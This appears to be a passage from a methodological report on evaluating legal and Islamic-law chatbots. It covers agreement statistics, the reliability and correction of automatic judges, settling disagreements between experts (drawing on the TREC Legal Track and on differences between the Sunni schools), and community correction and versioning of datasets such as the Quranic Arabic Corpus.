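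The set contains so few bad answers that it barely tests whether the muftis can recognise one, so a kappa of 0.05 doesn't show that they are careless. But the 80 per cent agreement is too reassuring, because they both failed only two of the 22 answers that at least one of them failed. A team should publish the four counts as well as kappa, and add more answers that it suspects are bad.

Kappa also doesn't reflect how serious a disagreement is. For marks on a scale, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, in which a gap of two marks counts four times as much as a gap of one. But neither version reflects what the disagreement is about, so a disagreement over tone can count as much as one over whether a couple are still married.

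### What the check on *IslamicLegalBench* covered

The two experts who checked o3's marks worked separately, without seeing each other's marks or o3's. They followed the same written manual as o3. An appendix to the paper gives kappa for each pair.

| Pair | Scores | Hallucination flag |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 0.732 | 0.721 |
| Judge and expert 1 | 0.779 | 0.767 |
| Judge and expert 2 | 0.839 | 0.865 |
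| Average of the two judge–expert pairs | 0.809 | 0.816 |

The main text gives a kappa of 0.816 as the overall agreement between the judge and the experts, but the appendix shows that this figure covers only the hallucination flag. The paper then restates it as 81.6 per cent agreement, which is a different quantity. If the judge and the experts had each flagged half the answers, a kappa of 0.816 would mean that they agreed on about 91 per cent of them, so reporting it as a percentage makes the judge look worse than it was.

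The judge agreed with each expert more than the experts agreed with each other, which suggests that o3 applied the manual much as a trained person would. But all three relied on the same references, so their agreement doesn't show that the references were correct.

The team took its sample only from the seven harder types of task. The six simple-recall types it left out make up 509 of the 718 questions and 46 per cent of the overall score. Most are easy to mark because an answer is clearly right or wrong, such as whether a book is Hanafi. The exception is the 83 questions asking which other jurists an author cites, where many answers were only partly correct.

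The sample also averages about 16 answers per model, too few to show whether o3 favours models from its own company. *GPBam* reports that earlier legal benchmarks found that automatic judges differ in severity, react to the wording of the prompt and prefer some families of models. GPT-5, made by OpenAI like o3, beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only two points, so even a slight preference could have decided first place.

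### How automatic judges compare with lawyers

The best result for automatic judges in law comes from *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from 340 law exams. Three legal experts marked 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their marks had a correlation of 0.70 but a weighted kappa of only 0.49, which suggests that they ranked the answers similarly but some marked more harshly. The researchers then left out each expert in turn and checked whether that expert or a panel of language models came closer to the other two experts' average mark. The panel was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. The paper concludes that the panel can replace experts on open questions.

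That conclusion is too strong, because the comparison favours a judge that avoids extreme marks. A middling mark is rarely far from the average of two people's marks, so such a judge may do well in the comparison even if it can't tell good work from bad.

That happened in Poland, where *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the exam for membership of the National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4o then marked their written answers, using the criteria and the correct legal analysis it had been given. Its highest score was 90 points, for Claude, and its lowest was 85, for the Polish model Bielik. The human examiners scored GPT-4.1 and Bielik 29 points apart. GPT-4o was especially generous about the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument, and it missed many weaknesses that the examiners had found.

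Other results fall in between. Four legal experts reviewed 50 cases for *AppellateGen* (2026), in which models write appeal judgments. The rank correlation between the automatic judge's marks and the experts' was 0.77 for consistency with the verdict but only 0.45 for consistency with the facts. Kappa was 0.45 on the paper's one categorical measure. Both *AppellateGen* and *LEXam* describe kappas below 0.5 as "substantial", but on the most widely used scale that word applies only to values above 0.6.

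*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tested language models on the harder task of judging whether passages picked out by software adequately explained a predicted outcome at the European Court of Human Rights. The models' agreement with a legal expert was mostly no better than fair, where fair means a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4. That figure is unreliable because the sample was only 30 documents. The models also often disagreed with one another about the same document.

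Automatic judges seem to do best when they compare a fairly short answer with a complete reference, and worst when they weigh a legal argument. Using several judges together helps. *GPBam* cites research on German exam scripts in which pooling three models raised weighted kappa with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model, provided that the models had the full grading material. But pooling can't remove an error that all three models share. Many of these judges are now old, and current models may well do better, so a team should test its own judge on its own questions.

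Without that step, automatic judges can favor different models, as happened in a pilot on Islamic writing. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* used two AI agents to assess texts that GPT-4o, Ansari and Fanar had written on prompts from Islamic blogs. One agent verified citations and scored six qualities, including structure and consistency with Islam. GPT-4o had the highest average score, 3.90 out of 5. The other agent compared the texts side by side for qualities such as tone, depth and originality, and Ansari came out ahead, winning 116 of 200 comparisons.

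The agents were judging different things, so both could be right. But on citations, where errors matter most, GPT-4o and Ansari scored almost the same (3.38 and 3.32). Only a scholar who had checked the same texts could tell whether a score of 3.38 reflects occasional wrong page numbers or frequently invented hadith.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

A team that knows how often its judge is wrong can correct the overall result. It needs two figures from a sample that experts have also marked. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

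true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, compared an automatic judge's marks for GPT-4o's answers with human marks.

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The humans accepted 72.0 per cent of the answers and the judge only 62.1 per cent, partly because it rejected answers that were right but short on detail. Sensitivity was 61.2 / 72.0 = 0.850 and specificity was 27.1 / 28.0 = 0.968. The formula gives (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.850 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.72, which matches the human rate because the error rates came from the same data. The formula is useful for new answers. If the judge passed 50 per cent of a new batch, the corrected figure would be about 57 per cent.

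The judge and the humans agreed on 88.3 per cent of the answers (a kappa of 0.74). The paper also reports a kappa of 0.88 for agreement between the two authors who did the human marking. They relied on official answers and the relevant documents rather than legal training, so the judge was not tested against lawyers' marking.

A lenient judge is more dangerous than a strict one. Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If 40 of 100 answers are good, the judge passes 36 of them and 18 of the 60 bad ones, giving a pass rate of 54 per cent. The formula corrects the pass rate to 40 per cent, but it can't identify the 18 bad answers that passed. They make up a third of all the answers the judge passed, so a team should not use such a judge to approve individual answers for the public.

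The correction also needs a lot of expert marking. With that judge and an observed pass rate of 30 per cent, Lee and colleagues calculate that a team needs about 200 expert-marked answers to get a 95 per cent confidence interval less than ten points wide. That is about 17 hours of work. The team can narrow the interval by adjusting the mix of good and bad answers. In this case, Lee and colleagues' method would call for roughly four bad answers for every good one.

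Sometimes it is better to ignore the judge and use only the experts' marks. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally reliable on good and bad answers must be right at least 85 per cent of the time before the corrected result can be more precise than the experts' marks alone. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* would be good enough, but by the same formula it would reduce the expert marking needed by only about a quarter, even if it marked an unlimited number of answers.

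The saving would be much larger if a team could measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows why this is risky. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Raw marks from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' marks with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind.

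The correction made things worse because the judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is zero for a judge that guesses, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. A different method, using separate expert marks for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead as 14.9 points. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most welcome answer.

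The next model that a fatwa service or a housing charity tests is usually a new version of its own system. An update that makes the answers longer could change the judge's error rates, so the team should budget for experts to mark a fresh sample of answers from each version.

Even then, the formula treats the expert's mark as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree, or that some agreed procedure has already settled their disagreements. The two experts on *IslamicLegalBench* disagreed, and o3's marks were closer to one expert's than to the other's. The error rates for o3 would therefore depend on whose marks the team used, so the team has to decide how to handle disagreements between its experts before it can calculate those rates.

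## Settling disagreements between experts

Two experts may give the same answer different marks for any of three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | A reviewer overlooks the sentence in which the chatbot names the Hanafi school | Appeal: another expert looks again and corrects the mark |
| An unclear rule | The rubric says an answer must "mention disagreement", and the reviewers differ on whether "some scholars disagree" is enough | The team rewrites the rule and re-marks the answers it affects |
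| A legitimate difference | A Hanafi mufti passes "pay zakat al-fitr in money" and a Shafi'i mufti fails it | The team accepts more than one answer, each tied to a school |

When experts disagree about an answer, the team has to work out whether one of them made a slip or they hold different opinions. Otherwise it may keep a wrong mark as if it were a valid opinion, or "correct" a valid opinion and so make one school's law the standard for everyone. Agreement figures such as Cohen's kappa don't show why experts disagree, so someone has to review the disputed answers. The best evidence on how to review them comes from American lawsuits.

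### A test that lawyers asked for

In an American lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents on a given subject. Lawyers call a document "responsive" if it falls within the request. When the US government sued the tobacco company Philip Morris, 25 archivists and lawyers spent six months reading about 200,000 White House emails that a keyword search had flagged. They had no time even to sample the other 19.8 million records.

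*An Uncommon Task* (Delgado, Barocas and Levy, 2022) traces the TREC Legal Track to that case. Jason Baron, director of litigation at the US National Archives, wanted to know whether newer search software could do better. He approached the head of TREC, a series of search-engine tests run by an American standards agency, and drafted a proposal with the computer scientist Douglas Oard. The track ran from 2006 to 2011.

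Lawyers associated with the Sedona Conference, a legal think tank, wrote five mock complaints for the first year, on matters such as deceptive advertising and insider trading. They also wrote the document requests that would follow from each. One request was for all documents about placing tobacco products in films and television shows. The teams had to search about seven million documents from real tobacco lawsuits.

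Most of the computer scientists were used to web search, where a few good results usually satisfy the user. But a lawyer needs nearly all the relevant documents, and may change their mind about what is relevant as they learn more about the case. In 2008 the organisers therefore put a senior litigator, called the Topic Authority, in charge of each request. The authority explained what the request covered, ruled on sample documents and decided appeals. This copied real practice, in which one senior lawyer certifies to the court that the search was complete, and any contractor must follow that lawyer's view of what is relevant.

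Each team could have up to ten hours of an authority's time per request. In 2009, 20 of the 24 submissions used less than half of that time (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, 2009). Teams that used more tended to do better, but the correlation (0.42) was weak and could have been due to chance. The seven authorities later wrote, in joint reflections for the TREC Legal Track, that good questions mattered more than long conversations. They found it easier to rule on a specific document than on a category in the abstract, and they complained that some teams never asked about "grey areas".

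Delgado and colleagues think the collaboration worked partly because lawyers had started it and partly because the two professions had similar prestige. The law also had existing rules about what a proper search requires. But many organisations spent a great deal of time on the track over six years, and nobody in it represented the ordinary people who sue or get sued. The seven people interviewed for the study had all coordinated the track, so they may have remembered it more fondly than the teams did.

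### The 2009 appeals

For 2009 the organisers switched to emails from the energy company Enron. They wrote a new mock complaint with seven requests, each with its own authority, and 11 teams took part. Nobody could read all 847,791 documents, so the organisers drew a sample for each request. Law students, other volunteers and two document-review firms labelled the samples first. The teams then saw the labels and could appeal any they thought wrong, giving written reasons, to the request's authority, whose decision was final.

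The reviewers assessed 49,285 documents. The teams appealed 2,976 of the labels, or 6 per cent, although Grossman and Cormack (2012) give the figure as 5 per cent in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*. The authorities upheld 2,652 of the appeals, or 89 per cent. Reviewers had left about 2,000 documents without a label, for example because they were illegible or longer than 300 pages.

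| | Final label: responsive | Final label: non-responsive | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First label: responsive (5,386) | 3,834 | 1,552 | 28.8% |
| First label: non-responsive (41,913) | 1,100 | 40,813 | 2.6% |

The authorities kept about 94 per cent of the first labels, and an earlier version of Grossman and Cormack's study, *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (2011), described those labels as about 95 per cent accurate. But the authorities overturned 29 per cent of the "responsive" labels. The overall rate was still high because 89 per cent of the labels were "non-responsive", and few of those changed. A reviewer who marked every document non-responsive would have matched 90 per cent of the final labels but found no responsive documents. The actual reviewers missed 1,100 (22 per cent) of the 4,934 documents finally judged responsive.

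The same thing can happen with a chatbot that only occasionally invents a hadith. The adjudicator can check every answer that carries the rare label, but checking random answers that carry the common label is slow. An authority checking "non-responsive" labels at random would have found one known error in every 38, whereas 84 per cent of the "non-responsive" labels that teams appealed were wrong.

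Appeals are an efficient way to find mistakes because people with a stake in the result look for them. However, a chatbot's developer has a reason to appeal only failing grades, so someone else, such as a second mufti, has to appeal undeserved passes.

Appeals also miss errors that nobody challenges. For one 2009 request, about Enron's contacts with financial analysts, no team appealed any of the 6,860 "non-responsive" labels, so Grossman and Cormack's table shows 100 per cent agreement between the reviewers and the authority. Hedin and colleagues consider the results for that request unreliable because there were no such appeals.

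One reviewer seems to have misunderstood the job, marking 64 per cent of a batch as responsive when the average for the other batches was 9 per cent. The reviewer may have been looking for documents relevant to any of the seven requests. The organisers discovered the problem through the appeals and discarded the batch. They could have found out sooner by comparing reviewers' rates, since they had assigned documents to batches at random.

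### How many disputes were slips

Grossman and Cormack found that only about 5 per cent of the overturned labels they reviewed were arguable, though they had expected most to be borderline cases. They took up to 50 reversals for each request and each kind of label, about 620 in all, and one of them reread each document alongside the request and the written guidelines. They judged the authority clearly right in nearly 90 per cent of cases and clearly wrong in about 5 per cent.

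Many of the mistakes were obvious. One request covered the destruction of documents, and a contract lawyer had marked an email as non-responsive even though its writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. Another reviewer had marked an email as responsive even though it used "rip it to shreds" as a figure of speech. An email about deleting spare copies of a credit list was arguable, because it was unclear whether deleting a duplicate counts as destruction.

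Grossman and Cormack also showed that people can disagree widely about a question that has a definite answer, so low agreement doesn't show that a question is a matter of opinion. They gave 11 people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, a sheet of 25 letter Ts and asked them to judge, without a ruler, which were taller than they were wide. The height and width of each T differed by more than 5 per cent. The 11 people gave nine different sets of answers, and their accuracy ranged from 48 to 96 per cent.

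The authorities made mistakes too. Grossman was the authority for the request about destroying documents. Cormack checked 100 of her reversals and questioned ten. She ruled on those ten again without seeing her earlier decisions, and repeated five, reversed three and called two arguable. These were the most doubtful of the 100, so her usual error rate was probably far below half. Still, her final ruling on a borderline document evidently depended partly on when she read it. In 2009 she could choose only "responsive" or "non-responsive". Adjudicators should have a third option, "arguable", because it gives the team a list of cases that need a clearer rule.

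The study has two serious limits. The researchers looked only at labels that teams had appealed successfully, and assumed that the teams mostly agreed with the labels they didn't appeal. Their estimate that 0.45 per cent of all the documents were arguable is therefore closer to a minimum. They also acknowledge that they were not independent. Grossman had served as an authority, and Cormack had competed for the University of Waterloo, whose successful appeals accounted for 1,336 of the 2,652 reversals, so some of the decisions they judged correct were almost certainly ones his team had won.

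Webber, Chandar and Carterette (2012), in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, object that the sample was biased because teams appealed only the labels they thought were beyond argument. They write that nobody knows how much disagreement comes from inattention and how much from different ideas of what is relevant. A year later, in *Document Features Predicting Assessor Disagreement*, Chandar, Webber and Carterette lean towards the second explanation, starting from the premise that people differ in their notion of relevance. They cite research in which a second reviewer confirmed a "relevant" label only two times in three. In a study by Barnett and Godjevac, seven teams reviewed the same 28,000 documents and all agreed on only 43 per cent of them.

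The objection about bias is right, but the low agreement rates don't show that relevance is uncertain, because the Ts produced similar rates. Grossman and Cormack's study is good evidence that at least 5 per cent of the first labels, roughly 2,300, were plain mistakes, but it can't show what share of all disagreement was legitimate. Measuring that would require an authority to check a random sample of labels, including ones nobody appealed, which is close to what Webber and his co-authors proposed in earlier work.

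A team should therefore look for slips first. They are common, and rereading an answer takes only a few minutes.

### Rewriting an unclear rule

If both reviewers have read the answer carefully and still disagree, the rule may be at fault. Writing more detailed instructions may not help. In *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement*, Webber, Toth and Desamito (2012) had two people label Legal Track documents, some with a short description of the topic and some with detailed guidelines. The guidelines did not significantly increase the pair's agreement with each other or with the official labels.

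Two people are too few to settle the matter, but the result is plausible. People with longer instructions can still overlook a sentence, and every new rule creates its own borderline cases. One 2009 request covered football and gambling on it. Its guidelines excluded jokes about football unless they referred to a particular player, team or game. Grossman and Cormack were still unsure about an email that made a whimsical remark about football on television.

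Rules probably help more when a team writes them to settle a real dispute. For the email about spare copies, the rule need only be one sentence saying whether deleting a duplicate counts as destruction. The team should then find the earlier documents that the rule affects and relabel them.

Everyone also needs to see the new rule. In 2009 the organisers asked the authorities not to volunteer to one team what they had discussed with another. This was fair in a competition, but it meant that some teams based their appeals on a cruder idea of relevance than the authority had already explained to others. A project with muftis or lawyers has no reason for such secrecy and can keep a shared, dated list of rulings.

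A team that can't afford two experts for every answer can try to predict which answers experts will disagree on. Chandar and colleagues did this for news articles, using where different search systems had ranked each one. For each topic, their method picked the ten articles most likely to cause a dispute. Reviewers had disagreed on 35 per cent of these, compared with 22 per cent of all articles. A team testing a chatbot could put its questions to several models and send a second expert those that get different answers. Nobody seems to have tested whether that works in law or religion.

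### Where one authority cannot settle the matter

A Topic Authority could make the final decision because the question was what one lawyer, acting for one client, would hand over. According to Hedin and colleagues, the authorities were supposed to consider legal strategy as well. Another good lawyer might have decided differently. In a separate task that reused old requests, the organisers treated earlier reviewers' labels as only "one opinion of relevance".

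No jurist has the authority to settle disagreements across the whole of Islamic law. A Hanafi adjudicator who ruled on every dispute by Hanafi law would mark correct Shafi'i answers as wrong, and would do so consistently, so a consistency check would not detect the error.

Courts can differ in the same way. In 2019, American federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the Civil Rights Act stopped an employer from dismissing someone for being gay. The court covering New York had ruled that it did, and the court covering Georgia had ruled that it didn't. A chatbot that gave either answer for the whole country would have been wrong. The Supreme Court settled the question in 2020, and after that a chatbot could give one answer. The Sunni schools have no court that can settle their differences this way, and most Muslim jurists don't think they need one.

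A team can distinguish a legitimate disagreement from a mistake by asking each expert whether the other's position is recognised, rather than whether they agree with it. A Shafi'i mufti who would never accept zakat al-fitr paid in money can still confirm that Hanafi jurists do. If the Hanafi mufti can't produce a recognised Hanafi source for a ruling, it is probably a mistake. Lawyers can do the same by asking for a decision that binds the courts in the relevant jurisdiction.

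*Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) relabelled a 2019 test of search engines and found that disagreements over the labels did not change the systems' ranking, although some models scored much worse with the new labels. This result may not hold where disagreements favour particular systems. If one chatbot leans towards Hanafi law and another towards Shafi'i law, the choice of adjudicator could determine which one ranks higher.

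### Scoring with several right answers

When a question names a school, a jurist of that school can decide any appeal. Each adjudicator then has the final say over one body of law, much as each Topic Authority had over one request. Jurists within a school also disagree. Abu Hanifa's pupils Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani often disagreed with their teacher, so a question may also have to specify either a particular jurist's opinion or the one the school's muftis now rely on.

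Many users don't mention a school, so a test should include questions like theirs. Each of these questions needs several reference answers, and the reviewer has to compare the whole answer with each reference in turn. A reviewer who picks the best match for each part separately can approve an answer that no school accepts.

Suppose a man washes for prayer, then cuts his hand and bleeds, and then touches his wife's arm. He asks whether he may pray without washing again.

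| | Does the bleeding break his ablution? | Does the touch break it? | May he pray without washing again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | Yes | No | No |
| Shafi'i | No | Yes | No |
| Chatbot | No | No | Yes |

The chatbot's first statement is correct under Shafi'i law and its second under Hanafi law, so a reviewer who marks them separately would pass both. But both schools require the man to wash again. Jurists call this mixing *talfiq*, and many of them forbid it when the result is something that no school allows. Similarly, in the estate where the wife may receive a ninth or an eighth, the other heirs' shares must come from the same system as hers.

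The reviewer should also record whether the answer names the school it follows. A Shafi'i user who reads a correct but unlabelled Hanafi ruling cannot tell that their own school disagrees.

Majority voting is a bad way to settle these disagreements. On a panel of three Hanafis and one Shafi'i, the Hanafi ruling would win whenever the two schools differ, simply because more Hanafis were invited. A team should keep the minority's mark and reasons, as appeal courts do when they publish dissenting judgments. The Mishnah records the opinions of single sages even though the law follows the majority, and one reason it gives is that a later court may want to rely on them.

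A team that keeps the marks separate can also report a score for each school. Suppose a system gives 200 answers, of which 150 pass under both Hanafi and Shafi'i law, 20 pass only under Hanafi law and 10 only under Shafi'i law. It scores 85 per cent for Hanafi users and 80 per cent for Shafi'i users. If a rival scores 82 per cent for both, the better choice depends on whom the service is for, and you couldn't see this from each system's average score.

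### Which school a model favours

*IslamicMMLU* includes a task that measures which Sunni school a model tends to follow. Its 800 multiple-choice questions don't mention a school, and each has four valid options, one for each school. A model with no preference should choose each school's answer about a quarter of the time.

Of the 26 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash came very close to an even split. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 35.6 per cent of the time, and the Arabic-focused models chose the Hanafi option 32 to 33 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to be more balanced. The paper suggests that the Arabic models learned from texts from the Gulf, where it says Hanafi law predominates. That is doubtful, because the Hanbali school is the traditional one in Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

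The paper's percentages and significance tests are also hard to reconcile. It reports that only Claude Opus 4.5 departed significantly from an even split after allowing for 26 tests. Its chi-squared value, which measures the distance from an even split, was 16. But if GPT-5.1 chose one school for 35.6 per cent of 800 answers, its value must be at least 48, however it divided the rest. The two results would be compatible only if the tests used about 250 answers or fewer. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the percentages are more useful than the claims about significance.

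The options are less distinct than they look. One question is about a previously married woman who wants to marry without a guardian. Under the Hanafi option the marriage is valid. Under the other three it isn't, and though their wording differs, choosing between the Maliki and Shafi'i options would make no practical difference to her. A model that chose evenly among the four schools would tell a quarter of such women that they may marry without a guardian and the rest that they may not.

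An even split between schools isn't necessarily desirable either. A model that follows a different school on each question may lead a user to mix schools in ways that many jurists forbid. Most Indonesian Muslims follow the Shafi'i school, so a service for them should favor that school and tell users that it does. The multiple-choice format also prevents the best reply, which is to explain how the schools differ or ask which one the user follows.

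The task covers only the Sunni schools and takes all its rulings from one twentieth-century encyclopedia, which limits its coverage of minority opinions within each school. A team could build a better test for its own service from about 50 open questions on which the schools give different practical instructions. Jurists from each school would record which school's ruling the system gave and whether it named the school. They should repeat the test in every language the service offers, because a model's Turkish training text may come mainly from Hanafi writers and its Indonesian text mainly from Shafi'i ones.

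## Correcting published datasets with a community

Mistakes that no reviewer notices stay in the dataset when it is published, and its users start to find them. Fixing such a mistake takes five steps. A user reports it, someone filters out the reports that are plainly wrong, an expert decides on the rest, the maintainers publish a new numbered version, and people who rely on earlier scores recalculate them.

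### Errors in well-known tests

MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, including law, that developers used for years to compare models. According to *Jais 3* (2026), an audit called MMLU-Redux estimated that 6.49 per cent of the test's questions contain errors, enough to change the ranking of models in the worst-affected subjects. DeepSeek and Alibaba have since reported scores on the corrected questions.

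Experts wrote the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and its organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed. That rule lets in faulty questions, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the reference answer is wrong. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. The organisers then had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported disagreement on about 18 per cent. They also started a version they can keep revising, and domain experts checked the exam further in 2026.

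Arabic tests have similar problems. The developers of the language model Jais 3 took 15 test sets, collected every question that at least one strong model had got wrong, and checked those questions for faults. They removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions, or 5.3 per cent. The share removed ranged from 0.6 per cent in a test of cultural knowledge to 18.2 per cent in a medical one. The method misses any error that the models share with the answer key. The developers also had an interest in the result, because they used these tests to evaluate their own model.

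Open questions may need the most correction, since a reference answer in prose can be incomplete in ways that a single letter can't. When Gaben and colleagues had experts recheck the suspect questions in *IslamicTurathBench*, the experts corrected 7.5 per cent of all the open questions that come without a passage, but only 1.1 per cent of the multiple-choice ones.

### How volunteers corrected the Quranic Arabic Corpus

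The Quranic Arabic Corpus, from the University of Leeds, gives the grammar of every word in the Qur'an, such as whether it is a verb and whether it is masculine. Researchers use it to train and check software, so its errors can spread into other work. Mouhoub still called it foundational in 2026.

*Morphological Annotation of Quranic Arabic* (Dukes and Habash, 2010) describes the first stages. Software labelled all 77,430 words, and a paid native speaker of Arabic then worked full-time for three months and revised the labels of 21,550. A trained linguist rechecked the whole text and changed 1,014. The team then put the corpus online and invited anyone to suggest corrections.

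In *Supervised Collaboration for Syntactic Annotation of Quranic Arabic*, Dukes, Atwell and Habash (2013) measured accuracy at each stage by comparing three random samples of 1,000 words with standard works of Quranic grammar. They counted a word as correct only if every label on it was right.

| Stage | Words fully correct |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 77.2% |
| After the two annotators | 89.6% |
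| After 3 months online, without supervisors | 92.5% |
| After 6 months online, the last 3 with supervisors | 96.9% |
| After 12 months online | 98.7% |

The first figure probably comes from a different measure, because Dukes and Habash found that the software got only 72 per cent of the words right. An accuracy of 89.6 per cent leaves about 8,050 faulty words, so the linguist who changed 1,014 had caught only about one in nine of the errors present before that review. Within a year the online project had reduced the number of faulty words to about 1,000.

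The project divided the power to make corrections among three roles.

| Role | Who | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Anyone who registered; about 100 people took part in a year | Suggest a correction on a public message board |
| Supervisor | A few contributors with academic credentials and a record of good suggestions | Veto a suggestion, but not change the data |
| Editor | Two project organisers | Change the data, after checking the reference works |

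In the first three months, without supervisors, 1,331 of 1,801 suggestions (74 per cent) led to valid corrections. In the next three, supervisors vetoed 401 of 1,728 suggestions, and 1,271 of the remaining 1,327 (96 per cent) proved valid. The contributors hadn't improved, since 1,271 is still 74 per cent of all 1,728 suggestions. Supervisors mainly saved the editors from checking hundreds of bad suggestions against a 12-volume grammar. Dukes and colleagues don't report how many of the 401 vetoes were mistaken, and a good suggestion that a supervisor vetoed would not have reached an editor.

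Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points (about 3,400 words) in the second three months, although editors accepted only 1,271 suggestions. Presumably they used many of the suggestions to find and fix the same mistake elsewhere. Other projects should do the same. For example, if a reader points out that one answer about zakat follows the wrong school, the maintainers should check every answer from the same source.

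The team also paid six people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had passed a short grammar test. Each checked the parts of speech of the same 500 words. Accuracy rose from 89.6 to 91.2 per cent, or eight more correct words. Unsupervised volunteers did slightly better, but the comparison is weak because they had three months and could discuss each word with one another.

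### When a report is wrong

About a quarter of the volunteers' suggestions were wrong, so the project needed a quick and polite way to reject them. In one thread, a contributor proposed an extra grammatical label for a noun in verse 5:24. A supervisor replied that the label applies only to accusative nouns and that this one was nominative, and cited the explanation on page 45 of the third volume of the reference grammar, where anyone could check it. The contributor agreed.

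In harder disputes, the participants first consulted the project's guidelines. If those didn't help, each side had to cite a published authority. If both sides could, the dispute was settled using the project's chosen reference works. The editors then updated the guidelines so that the same dispute would not come up again.

A thread about angels shows how the procedure works. A word in verse 13:11 that commentators take to mean angels has a feminine-looking ending, and the software had labelled it feminine. A volunteer objected on religious grounds, since the Qur'an criticises pagans for calling angels female. Another participant replied that the word was grammatically feminine, which didn't make angels female, and asked for a reference. A third counted the pronouns the Qur'an uses for angels and found masculine ones in 21 places and feminine ones in 11. The volunteer then found that Lane's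 *Lexicon*, a standard dictionary of classical Arabic, treats the word as masculine despite its form. That settled the matter, and the team rewrote the guidelines to explain that the corpus records grammatical gender.

The volunteer's label was right, but the argument for it had little to do with grammar. The project asked for a source, which turned a doctrinal complaint into a question that could be settled with a dictionary.

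This doesn't work if the authorities divide along sectarian lines. Verse 5:6 tells believers to wash their faces and arms and wipe their heads before prayer, and then mentions their feet. In the most widely used reading, the word for feet is in the accusative. Sunni scholars connect it to "wash" and Twelver scholars connect it to "wipe", so Sunnis wash their feet before prayer and Twelvers wipe them. Under the corpus's rule, annotators would follow the chosen reference grammar, and the data would present one sect's law as a plain fact of grammar.

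Dukes and colleagues considered allowing two labels for an ambiguous word but found no demand for it, because discussion always seemed to end in agreement. But they had measured accuracy only on the labels for individual words, and both sects can agree that "feet" is accusative. They disagree about how the words connect, which the corpus records in a separate layer that was unfinished at the time. A dataset meant for both sects should record both connections and who holds each.

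### Publishing the correction

An agreed correction helps people who download a dataset only if their file includes it. According to the *Version 0.4 Release Notes* (2011), the Leeds team checked more than 500 volunteer suggestions against traditional grammars for the May 2011 release of the Quranic Arabic Corpus. The project's home page still announces version 0.4. But an experienced participant was still confirming errors on the project's *Message Board* in 2017, and those corrections cannot have been in the 2011 release.

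The board lists 5,234 messages as resolved and 2,380 as new or still under discussion. It also shows how a community can shrink. All 43 messages on one page of the list, from November 2016 to June 2017, came from two people, one asking and the other answering. Most replies took a few days, but one confirmed error had waited five months. A project that depends on volunteers should plan for a time when only one remains.

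The sixth version of *MASAQ* (Sawalha, 2024), another dataset of Quranic grammar, has its own permanent identifier. Researchers can therefore cite the exact data behind a result, and readers can tell whether a later correction affects that result.

*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of questions about long documents, comes with a log of every change and the original file for comparison. The maintainers admit that 13 log entries give no reason for the change. For about 95 questions, a capable system disagreed with the answer key but the maintainers couldn't prove the key wrong, so they documented the dispute and kept the answer. Datasets of religious law need a "disputed" status even more, because without it the maintainers have to accept or reject every objection.

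*IslamicLegalBench* could use such a log for its question about forward sales, whose reference answer appears to omit one of Abu Hanifa's conditions. If a second Hanafi jurist confirmed the omission, the entry might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Abu Hanifa's conditions for a forward sale |
| Old answer | Six conditions |
| New answer | Seven, adding the place of delivery if the goods are costly to carry |
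| Evidence | Al-Quduri's manual and the *Hidaya*, with edition and page |
| Decision | Names of the person who reported it and the jurist who decided, with the date |
| Other questions affected | The false-premise question whose answer says there are exactly six |
| Scores affected | Every model's answers to both questions |

People often forget the last two fields. Questions that share a source or were adapted from one another usually share errors, so correcting only one can make the test inconsistent.

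### Scoring old results again

One correction to that list of conditions would hardly change the ranking, since each question of this type is worth only about 0.23 points of the overall score. But the four commercial models scored so closely when tested without worked examples that six such corrections could move the last of them to first place, if all six favoured that model.

A team needs the models' original answers to rescore old results. Gaben and colleagues published their questions and scores but not the raw answers from the ten systems. If someone corrects a reference answer, outsiders will have to run the systems again, and a company may have changed or withdrawn its model by then. Gaben and colleagues ask later users to state the test version, model version and date, which at least prevents people from accidentally comparing scores based on different answer keys.

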